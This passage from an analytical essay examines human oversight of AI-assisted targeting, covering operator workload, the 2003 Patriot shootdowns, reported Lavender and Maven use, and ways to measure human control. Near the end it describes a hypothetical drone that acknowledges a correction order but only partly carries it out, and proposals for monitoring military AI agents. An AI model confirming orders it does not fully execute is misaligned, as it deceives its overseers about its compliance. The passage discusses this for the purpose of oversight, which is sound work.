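Designers can also avoid the problem by not having the system recommend an option. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype should list every missile that could reach a new target but leave the choice to the operator. A computer is good at the tedious work of checking 128 missiles for enough fuel and the right warhead, but choosing the best one may depend on information it lacks.

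Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots given none, but pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless a decision aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft rather than tell the pilot what to do. A weapon's screen could likewise outline a vehicle and highlight its tracks, turret or markings without labelling it hostile.

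This slows decisions, since the Tomahawk students decided faster with a recommendation. It can also reduce accuracy. Suppose an operator working alone identifies 90 per cent of vehicles correctly. With software, she is right 98 per cent of the time when its advice is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, her overall accuracy rises to 95.6 per cent. But if an enemy's decoys cut the software's accuracy to 80 per cent, hers falls to 88.4 per cent, which is worse than she would do alone. In this example, the software improves her accuracy only if it is right more than about 83 per cent of the time, so recommendations that help operators in trials could make them less accurate in battle.

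## Time, workload and approval in name only

An operator with no bias towards the machine can still give only nominal approval, signing off on strikes without really assessing the targets, because there are too many or she has too little time for each.

Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an operator needs five minutes to check one properly. She can check 12 of the 60. If she spots 70 per cent of the errors among the targets she checks, she catches 14 per cent of all the errors (0.2 × 0.7). She could instead give every target one minute, but that may be too short to find the satellite image that would reveal a mistake.

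How much control she has depends on what happens to the 48 targets she didn't reach. If they stay off the strike list, the army attacks fewer targets, but a person has assessed each one it attacks. If her commander expects 60 approvals an hour, she has to approve most of the targets without assessing them.

Drinkall traces armies' desire for this pace to the American strategist John Boyd, who described air combat in the Korean War as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Later US doctrine held that success often depends on completing the cycle faster and more accurately than the enemy. Once software has sped up the observing, the human decision may be the slowest step left, which would make it the obvious place to save time.

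### How many weapons one person can supervise

A rule of thumb from robotics estimates how many machines one person can handle:

number of systems ≈ (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each needs attention) + 1.

If a munition can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 munitions. While the first searches alone, she gives the other six 20 seconds each, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

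Seven munitions is the most she can handle, because they take up all of her attention in every 140 seconds and leave no time to ask a colleague or look longer at a doubtful vehicle. The attention time must also include working out where each munition is and what its camera shows. If that adds 10 seconds per munition, the maximum drops from 7 to 5. If she can safely leave a munition alone for only 40 seconds because there is a busy road below, the maximum drops to 3, even without the extra 10 seconds.

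Designers can also raise the number of munitions the formula allows per operator without improving control. If each munition prompts the operator only once every 20 minutes, the formula allows her 61 of them, but she sees very little of what each one does. For weapons, the time a munition can be left unattended should be based on how long the situation is likely to stay safe, rather than how long the machine can keep going without help.

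### Several alerts at once

The formula assumes that the munitions signal their attacks one at a time. Suppose instead that all seven signal an attack at the same moment, each with a 30-second abort window. As in the earlier example, the link and the weapon's response take 4 seconds, leaving 26 for assessment. The operator needs 20 seconds to assess one target properly, so she would finish the second after 40 seconds, too late to abort that attack. If she divided the 26 seconds equally, each target would get less than 4 seconds.

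Alerts often overlap even when the workload is light. If each of the seven munitions sends an alert at random about once every 10 minutes, and each alert takes the operator 20 seconds, she is busy only 23 per cent of the time. But the chance that another munition sends an alert during those 20 seconds is still 18 per cent (1 − e^(−0.2)). In battle the chance is probably higher, because one convoy, one set of decoys or one fault in shared software can cause several munitions to send alerts together.

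Delays also grow much faster than the workload. If a large number of weapons send alerts at random and each alert takes exactly 20 seconds to assess,

average wait = 20*u* / (2(1 − *u*)) seconds,

where *u* is the share of the time that the operator is busy.

| Share of time busy | Average wait before she looks at an alert |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 seconds |
| 50% | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds |

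The original timing example had 6 seconds to spare. The average alert waits longer than that once the operator is busy more than about 38 per cent of the time, and some alerts wait much longer. An army that wants its operators to have a working veto must therefore leave them idle for most of a shift, which staffing planners may see as waste.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

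According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they complied with their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

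They also had little to check the computer's answer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. One of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used had not been loaded. The Tornado's own identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and matched to the threat from Iraq.

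More time would have helped in this case because new information was about to arrive. If the Tornado had kept flying straight at the battery, another minute looking at the same symbol might have changed nothing. The crew also had good reason not to wait, since a real missile could have killed them.

A Patriot missile also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both incidents and found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. The design would have suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

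Missiles were so rare among the flights that software mistaking just 1 flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The crews' habit of trusting the software worked well against the missiles, and the board judged that part of Patriot's performance a substantial success. But it still recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

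Operators might not have been ready to use that control. In a briefing described in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the US Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

### Lavender and the 20-second check

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza to kill (Fortune, 2024). Their account relied on anonymous intelligence sources. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the system marked tens of thousands of people as suspects. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to check why the system had selected someone or to examine the underlying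 intelligence.

One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Another, quoted by Common Dreams, described verifying a target for "just a few seconds".

Ynetnews adds that, according to the sources, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found them 90 per cent accurate, which led the military to approve the system's extensive use. If that is right, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list were not operatives. Checking that a target was male would catch only the women among them. If 20 of the 100 were women, the other 80 would pass the check even if the officer had two minutes to do it. On this account, the most important human decision was to accept a known error rate for the whole list, and the officers who approved each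 name could do little to correct it.

A proper check may have been feasible. If the list had 30,000 names and an officer needed half an hour to check each one, the work would have taken 15,000 hours. Forty officers working 12 hours a day could have finished it in about a month, but the army would have had fewer targets in the first weeks. One intelligence officer told reporters that superiors were always pressing for more targets.

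The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the account. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024) and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, a denial that The Conversation also quoted. It told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and operatives and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

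The military's description of its rules and the sources' description of their work could both be accurate, because officers under pressure may skip an independent check that a directive requires. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the software identified people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. The 20-second figure comes from a detailed account, but it remains an allegation by anonymous sources.

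Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Even on the sources' account, it proposed targets, people approved them, and other people carried out the strikes.

Lavender is still evidence about human approval, because many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons also rely on a person to accept or reject a target that a machine has selected. If officers with hours to spare approve names after a few seconds, an operator whose munition is already circling is unlikely to do better under the same pressure. The comparison has limits, since the operator might have live video of the target, while the officers had a file on a person. Lavender is also not evidence of how a weapon behaves when nobody approves its strikes.

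### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have openly described the role of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications, suggests which unit could strike a target, and proposes weapons and routes. According to a White House count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions.

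O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people can review targets in parallel and can start days before the first strike. Calculating the review time would require knowing how many reviewers there were and how long they worked. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review was exceedingly small, which is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

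Other figures are less certain. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, a language model. But on 11 March, well into the second week, Cooper put the American total at just over 5,500. Unless the two figures measure different things, both can be correct only if the campaign nearly stopped after the fourth day.

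The missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day has drawn the most attention. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts exceed 170. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in this strike and another at Lamerd. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry.

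Accounts of how the mistake happened come mostly from unnamed officials:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the site had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the school or failed to record it.
- Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays a later Bloomberg report on the Pentagon inquiry. Officials described old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
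- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision.

These accounts agree that the record was outdated but disagree on how much the AI contributed. Woodcock and Dorsey think it is a mistake to look only for a machine error. They argue that the software helped turn an old human error into a strike faster and left fewer chances to notice it. That is plausible, but their argument depends on whether the reviewers would have caught the error at a slower pace.

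According to Albergotti's description of normal practice, reviewers would have looked at the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If so, they had far longer than 20 seconds and still approved it. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to question the record. Approval can therefore be nominal even when there is no rush, if the reviewer sees only the information that produced the mistake.

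Analysts may have been too overworked to keep the record itself up to date. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, whose testimony Woodcock and Dorsey cite, alleged that facility records went years without review. The agency's own rules required analysts to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years. If the allegation is true, analysts were short of time long before anyone used Maven.

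### Rules that could restore judgement

A minimum review time would stop an officer from approving a target after a few seconds. It would also show how many more reviewers a faster campaign needs. If every target needed ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work, or about 21 reviewers for one eight-hour shift, which a headquarters could staff. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, which would require about 167 reviewers working at all times.

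But an officer can spend ten minutes just waiting for the button to unlock. The rule would also have to specify what to check, such as a recent image, an older one for comparison and any note from another analyst. The Decoder reports that after Minab, experts suggested an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) says that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such a tool could give reviewers more time for doubtful cases, provided it doesn't draw on the same outdated database.

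A cap on approvals limits one person's workload. The operator in the opening example needs five minutes per target, so her cap would be 12 an hour, and the software would have to rank its 60 proposals. The cap would fail if the other 48 went ahead anyway, or if commanders treated 12 as a quota. The army would also miss some fleeting targets. Commanders would probably ask for exceptions, and if they could grant these themselves, they would grant the most on busy days, when reviewers were most tired.

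Neither rule helps a reviewer who cannot refuse in practice. An officer may have the formal power to reject a target but know that her superiors count approvals. She may also have to write a report for each refusal, while approving takes one click. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but they had been trained to fire. To make refusal a real option, an army could require as much explanation for approving a target as for rejecting it, and never let a strike go ahead by default when time runs out. Some refusals will turn out to be wrong, and the army would also have to protect the officers who made them.

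Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such checks would help reviewers learn which targets need more of their time. Without them, an officer who mistakenly approves a strike on a school may make the same mistake again.

There is also a legal reason to set such limits before a war. The duty to verify targets extends only to what is feasible in the circumstances. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that a very fast campaign could lower that standard. If armies come to regard one minute per target as normal, a commander can argue that no further check was feasible, even though the army created the shortage of time. A minimum time per target, fixed in advance, would make that argument harder.

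### When there is no time to review

The main objection to these rules is that defence against fast missiles leaves no time for them. A battery with one minute to respond cannot meet a two-minute minimum, and a cap on approvals would let through any missiles beyond the cap. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy attacks would need Patriot's automatic design, even as it called for more human control.

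The objection is sound for incoming missiles. A person who has a few seconds to confirm each interception adds little except delay, and it is more honest to treat the commander who turns on the automatic mode as the one who decides. That commander can judge how likely a heavy attack is and what else is in the sky. The army can also do much to protect friendly aircraft beforehand, without requiring anything of the crew in the last minute. In Kuwait it could have set narrower criteria and loaded all the identification codes, and the board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

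The objection is much harder to apply to a building that has been on a target list for years. An attacker may want to hit many such buildings at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out, but it can review the list before choosing the day. A mobile launcher preparing to fire at a city is an intermediate case, because it may leave within minutes. Reviewers could study the surrounding area in advance, so that at the last check they only have to establish whether anything has changed.

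Any exception for urgent defence needs its own conditions. In 2003 the Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. They had permission only to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and the crew fired at the Tornado under that permission.

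## Measuring human control

Minimum review times and caps on approvals are easy to audit with a clock or a counter, but compliance with them is weak evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. Researchers have proposed more direct measures, such as how much a person influences the decision to strike and how often the person is right to accept or refuse a machine's advice.

### The human share of a decision

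*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a score for how much of a decision comes from the person rather than the machine. The score is called responsibility, but it measures causal influence on the outcome, not blame. It is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the outcome and 1 if that output has no bearing on the outcome.

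The score is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when an outcome is certain and rises as the outcome becomes harder to guess. In bits, it is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while an event that happens 95 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits.

If Z is the action, such as striking or not striking, then

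human share = H(Z | machine variables) / H(Z).

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine supplied, including its sensor readings, its analysis and its choice of action. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person.

Suppose software assesses 1,000 vehicles and recommends striking half of them. The operator follows its advice 95 per cent of the time, whichever way it points. She therefore approves 500 strikes and refuses 500, so her decision about any one vehicle is as hard to guess as a coin toss, and H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can guess her decision with 95 per cent certainty, which leaves

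−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

Her share is 0.29 / 1, or 0.29. She departed from the advice in only 5 per cent of cases, so this does not mean that she decided 29 per cent of them. If she followed the advice 99 per cent of the time, her share would be about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer applied a simplified version to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator also has her own evidence, such as an optical image when the weapon uses radio signals, and she combines the two sources perfectly. Her share falls below 20 per cent if the weapon is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and it is close to zero if the weapon is more than three times as good.

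The operator's share rises again if she and the weapon's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because she then has reason to discount advice that reflects their priorities. When the weapon is three times as good as she is, a large disagreement raises her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

Douer and Meyer conclude from results like these that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The model supports this conclusion when the machine detects everything the operator does, and detects it better. The conclusion is less persuasive as a general forecast, because the model does not test their prediction that future weapons will almost certainly outperform people at distinguishing civilians from combatants. The model also leaves out time, so a person who must approve each strike gets the same score as one who can only veto it, even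 if the veto would often come too late.

### Why influence is not the same as control

An operator who decides whether to strike each vehicle by tossing a coin has complete influence over the strikes and gets the highest possible score, although she exercises no judgement. Knowing the machine's recommendation does not help predict a coin toss, so all the uncertainty about her decisions remains and her share is 1.

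Ordinary scores have the same weakness. Suppose the software is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 vehicles, equally often in each direction. A careful operator overrules exactly those 50 recommendations and makes no errors. A careless operator overrules 50 at random, so on average she leaves 47.5 of the software's errors in place and adds 47.5 of her own, for a total of 95. Yet both operators follow the recommendations 95 per cent of the time, and both have a share of 0.29.

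Low scores can mislead too. If the software makes no mistakes for a month, an operator who examines every vehicle and rightly agrees each time has a share of 0, and so does a colleague who agrees without looking. The first operator would have stopped a mistake, but a month without mistakes provides no evidence of that. Better software therefore tends to lower the human share even if the operator checks as carefully as before.

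The result also depends on which cases the army records. Many operators would see only the vehicles that the software recommends striking. The recommendation never varies in a log of those cases, so it cannot help predict an operator's decision, and the simplified formula gives a share of 1 even if she refused only one strike in 1,000. If she refused none, the formula divides zero by zero. A sound calculation also needs records of the vehicles that the software did not recommend striking.

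Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires *some* causal influence, which is a weaker claim than that more influence means better control. They offer the score as an additional tool for comparing designs. An army can use it before buying a system to check whether the operator's planned role would add almost nothing.

### Measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and how much they felt they had contributed. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective. Intact and defective items overlapped in length, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed a machine's separate classification of the item.

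The researchers made the task easy for half of the students and hard for the other half. Each student worked through 100 items with a machine that was right about 87 per cent of the time and 100 with one that was right about 69 per cent of the time. The researchers analysed the second 50 items from each set. The easy and hard tasks gave the students levels of ability that matched those of the two machines.

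| Student's task | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |

The last row has the largest gap. These students overestimated their ability and overruled a machine much better than they were. They would have done better by following the light every time. A higher human share was associated with worse decisions, so a rule requiring a minimum share could reward the same mistake.

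In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task. With the accurate machine, the measured share was 43 per cent, almost the same as before. The students also used an equally capable machine with a much more cautious setting, which flagged nearly every defective item but also 65 per cent of the intact ones. With this machine, the predicted share rose to 73 per cent and the measured share to 85 per cent. As the model predicts, people relied less on a machine set to different priorities from their own.

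Across the six conditions, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This shows that the two rose and fell together, but the correlation would be just as high if one of them were consistently too low.

The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the hard task gave themselves an average of 2.5 with the accurate machine and 4.3 with the less accurate one. The pattern of felt responsibility followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94. But the students' opinion of the machine influenced these ratings more than their actual contribution did.

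The participants' ratings suggest that an army could learn something by asking its weapon operators whether they feel in control. However, the participants learned after every item whether they had been right, while an operator may never find out whether a vehicle was a tank. Most participants were engineering students, and the task was abstract, with no lives at stake.

### Right and wrong refusals

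The override rate, the share of recommendations that an operator refuses, is easy to count and easy to misread. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommended strikes are mistakes, and compare three operators:

| Operator | Wrong recommendations refused | Right recommendations refused | Override rate | Wrong strikes approved per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 10% | 13% | 15 |
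| Refuses at random | 13% | 13% | 13% | About 44 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 30% | 33% | 5 |

The careful operator and the one who refuses at random have the same override rate, but the second approves almost three times as many wrong strikes. The rate also depends on how often the software is wrong. If decoys raised the share of wrong recommendations from 5 to 20 per cent, the careful operator's override rate would rise from 13 to 22 per cent, although her judgement had not changed. A commander who saw only the override rate might think she had become more vigilant.

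An army therefore needs to measure at least two rates: how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Even these can mislead, because an operator who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance on a machine from cases where the person's first judgement already matched its advice.

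The remedy is to record the operator's judgement before the advice appears and count only the cases where the two differ. "Relative AI-reliance" is how often people switch when they were wrong and the machine is right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the machine is wrong. An operator who recognises an ambulance but approves the strike after the software labels it a troop carrier lowers her self-reliance score. Recording judgements first would also have shown how much of the West Point cadets' apparent rejection of correct advice was real. But if the weapon's screen shows the label first in use, a test that asks for a judgement beforehand measures performance on a different task.

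Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar and perception, separates an operator's skill from her readiness to refuse. The "signal" here is a mistaken recommendation. Let *H* be the share of wrong recommendations she refuses and *F* the share of right ones she refuses. Then

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), and

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity is zero for someone who cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The criterion is positive for someone inclined to approve and negative for someone inclined to refuse.

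The careful and suspicious operators in the table are equally good at telling mistakes from correct identifications, each with a sensitivity of about 1.8. Their criteria are 0.4 and −0.4 respectively, so the suspicious operator needs less doubt to refuse. The operator who refuses at random has a sensitivity of 0.

Measuring sensitivity helps in judging a training course. If operators refuse 70 per cent of wrong recommendations before the course and 90 per cent afterwards, the result depends on how often they also refuse right ones. If those refusals rise from 10 to 30 per cent, sensitivity stays at 1.8 and the course has only made operators more suspicious. If they stay at 10 per cent, sensitivity rises from 1.8 to about 2.6, which means operators have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

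*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to the design of AI advice. It argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. With systems built around hypotheses, which leave people to weigh the evidence instead of recommending an answer, people required about as much evidence as they did without AI. This gives some support for weapon displays that highlight a vehicle's features without labelling it hostile.

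The theory can also calculate the best threshold, but only after someone has put values on the outcomes. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which develops tests of how well people work with AI, a checker should act when the evidence for an error exceeds

(right cases / wrong cases) × (what is at stake in a right case / what is at stake in a wrong case).

In the example, correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 1, and the operator should refuse when the evidence fits a mistake better than a correct identification. If a wrong strike is 190 times as bad, she should approve only when the evidence fits a correct identification more than ten times better than a mistake. The law of armed conflict does not set this ratio, so people have to decide how ready operators should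 be to approve. The measurements can show that an army's operators have become readier to do so.

### Situation-awareness probes

An operator can make the right decision by luck, or because the software was right. Situation awareness is her knowledge of what is in the scene, what it means and what will probably happen next.

Researchers measure pilots' situation awareness by freezing a simulator at an unexpected moment, blanking the screens and asking questions. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed the best-known version of this method. For the farmland munition, testers could ask the operator where it is, how old the last image was, whether any medical vehicles are nearby, what the munition will do in the next minute, and whether she could still stop it. They would then compare her answers with the simulator's record.

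The operator's confident wrong answers deserve the most attention, because she has no reason to abort an attack she thinks she understands.

Freezing the simulator to question an operator interrupts the task. Testers can instead ask questions while the task continues and time the replies, but this adds to the operator's workload. Either way, operators learn from the questions what the testers care about, so the testers need to vary them. Testers should also avoid marking operators down for forgetting something they could read off the screen in a second, such as a fuel level.

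*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes monitoring something similar during real missions. It covers military AI agents that are built on language models and related technology and that plan and coordinate by themselves. One of its measures is the largest gap between the agent's confidence in an assessment and the operator's. In the paper's invented scenario, an enemy feeds false data to eight surveillance drones. Three of them identify a valuable target that the operator hasn't accepted, and the widening gap triggers an alarm.

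The measure would fail if the operator believed the false data. An operator who accepts whatever the machine reports would show no gap between their beliefs and its reports, so automation bias would register as perfect agreement. In an exercise, testers can avoid this by comparing both the operator's beliefs and the machine's reports with the actual situation.

Another of Sahoo's proposals is easier to apply to weapons. The system periodically sends the machine a small, harmless correction that looks like a routine command, then measures how much of the intended change occurs. In the scenario, one drone acknowledges an order to ignore the false target but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from it. A weapon could likewise confirm an order without fully carrying it out, and a log of confirmations alone would not show this.

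### Planted errors

In combat, nobody can reliably calculate how many of a weapon's targeting mistakes operators stop. When an operator refuses a strike on a vehicle, the vehicle usually drives on and the army may never learn what it was. If the army inspects only the places it hits, it finds the mistakes operators approved but none of those they prevented. Testers can avoid this problem by planting mistakes they already know about.

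*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes a drill in which an organisation secretly puts errors into an AI system's advice and checks whether the user rejects them, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The investigators choose the errors, assess the risk, run the drill, look for any harm it caused, and help the users who failed.

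Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following a machine's advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so testers need to know how operators perform without the software. If most operators cannot recognise an ambulance in an unlabelled image, missing it in the drill shows that the image was poor, but little about how much they trust the machine. The planted errors should also resemble the software's real ones, because an operator who catches a tractor labelled as a tank may still miss an armoured ambulance labelled as one.

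Safety limits how realistic drills can be. Hunter and colleagues would run drills for nuclear command and control only in a training environment, because misleading the user of a live system is always too dangerous. The same reasoning applies to any armed weapon, since a false label could kill someone if the operator missed it. Drills can also make people anxious or teach them to reject good advice, so Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each one.

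For weapons, the result that matters is the share of planted errors that operators stop *in time*. Suppose testers plant 100 errors in a simulator that reproduces link failures:

- the link is down during 20 of them;
- the operators notice 60 of the other 80;
- they order an abort in 55 of those cases;
- the abort takes effect before impact in 48.

The overall figure is 48 per cent, but the breakdown shows what to fix. Better training might help with the 20 visible errors that operators missed, and a faster link might let them stop some of the 7 attacks that they acted too late to prevent. In the 5 cases in which they noticed a mistake and let it pass, they may have lacked the authority to intervene or been under pressure from a commander.

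Operators who expect a planted error in every tenth case will look harder than they would in a real mission, where errors may be rare. If testers instead plant one error in every 200 recommendations, they need 10,000 recommendations to include 50 errors. At 12 recommendations an hour, that takes 833 hours, or about 21 hours for each of 40 operators. Even then, if the operators stop 35 of the 50 errors, the true rate at which they stop errors could plausibly be from about 57 to 83 per cent.

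The formula for sensitivity can also fail when the number of errors is small. An operator who catches 5 errors out of 5 has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total, so 5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

### A test programme

A test of operators alone cannot show whether people control a weapon, because the result also depends on what the software gets wrong and whether the link works. An army could join these measurements in the following order:

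1. Fix the software version, the types of target, the area and the expected jamming.
2. Measure how often the software detects real targets and how often it wrongly matches each kind of civilian object, with the 3/*n* rule as a guide to what a clean record proves.
3. Measure the link's delays and failures during abort windows, under jamming.
4. Replay those link conditions in a simulator, with planted errors based on the software's real mistakes, at both normal and peak workloads.
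5. Run complete trials on a range with inert munitions, to check that orders to abort actually stop attacks.
6. Repeat the affected steps after a change in the software, the screen or the mission.

The results can then be combined:

expected wrongful strikes = expected false matches × (1 − share of mistakes stopped in time).

The search of 40 square kilometres of farmland produced an expected 0.2 false matches. If operators stop 48 per cent of them, about 0.10 wrongful strikes remain per mission, or one for every ten missions. If jamming cuts the share they stop to 20 per cent, 0.16 remain. Searching a tenth of the area, with the same density of vehicles and operators still stopping 48 per cent of false matches, would reduce wrongful strikes to about 0.01 per mission. In this example, limiting the area protects civilians far more than any likely improvement in the operators.

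The formula assumes that operators stop the software's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. Dust that hides a red cross from the software may hide it from the operator too, so the real figure could be worse. This is why step 5 uses complete trials.

### What the logs must record

Each measure needs its own records, and an army that decides what to log after an accident will find that some of them don't exist. For every recommendation, a useful log would contain:

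- the times at which the weapon sent its notice, the operator's screen showed it, she decided, and the weapon received and carried out her command, all on synchronised clocks;
- the picture as she saw it, including its resolution and age, as well as the weapon's original image;
- the software version, its classification and confidence score, and the limits on the mission;
- the objects that the software examined and left alone;
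- how many other alerts were waiting;
- her decision, any reason she gave, and anyone who overruled her;
- what the object turned out to be, if anyone found out.

The original image by itself could make an operator look careless, because a marking that is clear in that image may have been unrecognisable on her screen. The log should also leave the last entry blank when nobody knows the answer. If analysts fill it in with the software's own classification, the software will always appear correct.

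If jamming keeps a munition from transmitting its records before it explodes, the control station will still have its own record of the exchange. In Sahoo's scheme, a serious loss of control triggers a review to reconstruct events from the agents' logs, find the cause and determine who was accountable. In the scenario, the reviewers can trace the drones' false belief to a single sensor feed because there is a record of where each piece of evidence came from.

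Logs can also change the behaviour they record. If officers expect punishment for fast approvals, some will simply wait before they approve. An army could reduce this by keeping drill results out of disciplinary files, though it could hardly promise to ignore the log of a strike that killed civilians.

### A number as a legal threshold

A numerical threshold would be attractive in law because it could specify how well a person must perform the role described by a scale of control such as Amoroso and Tamburrini's. Arms control law already sets such thresholds for equipment. The 1996 protocol on landmines, for example, allows no more than 10 per cent of certain mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Human performance is harder to measure this way, because people get tired and can try harder during a test.

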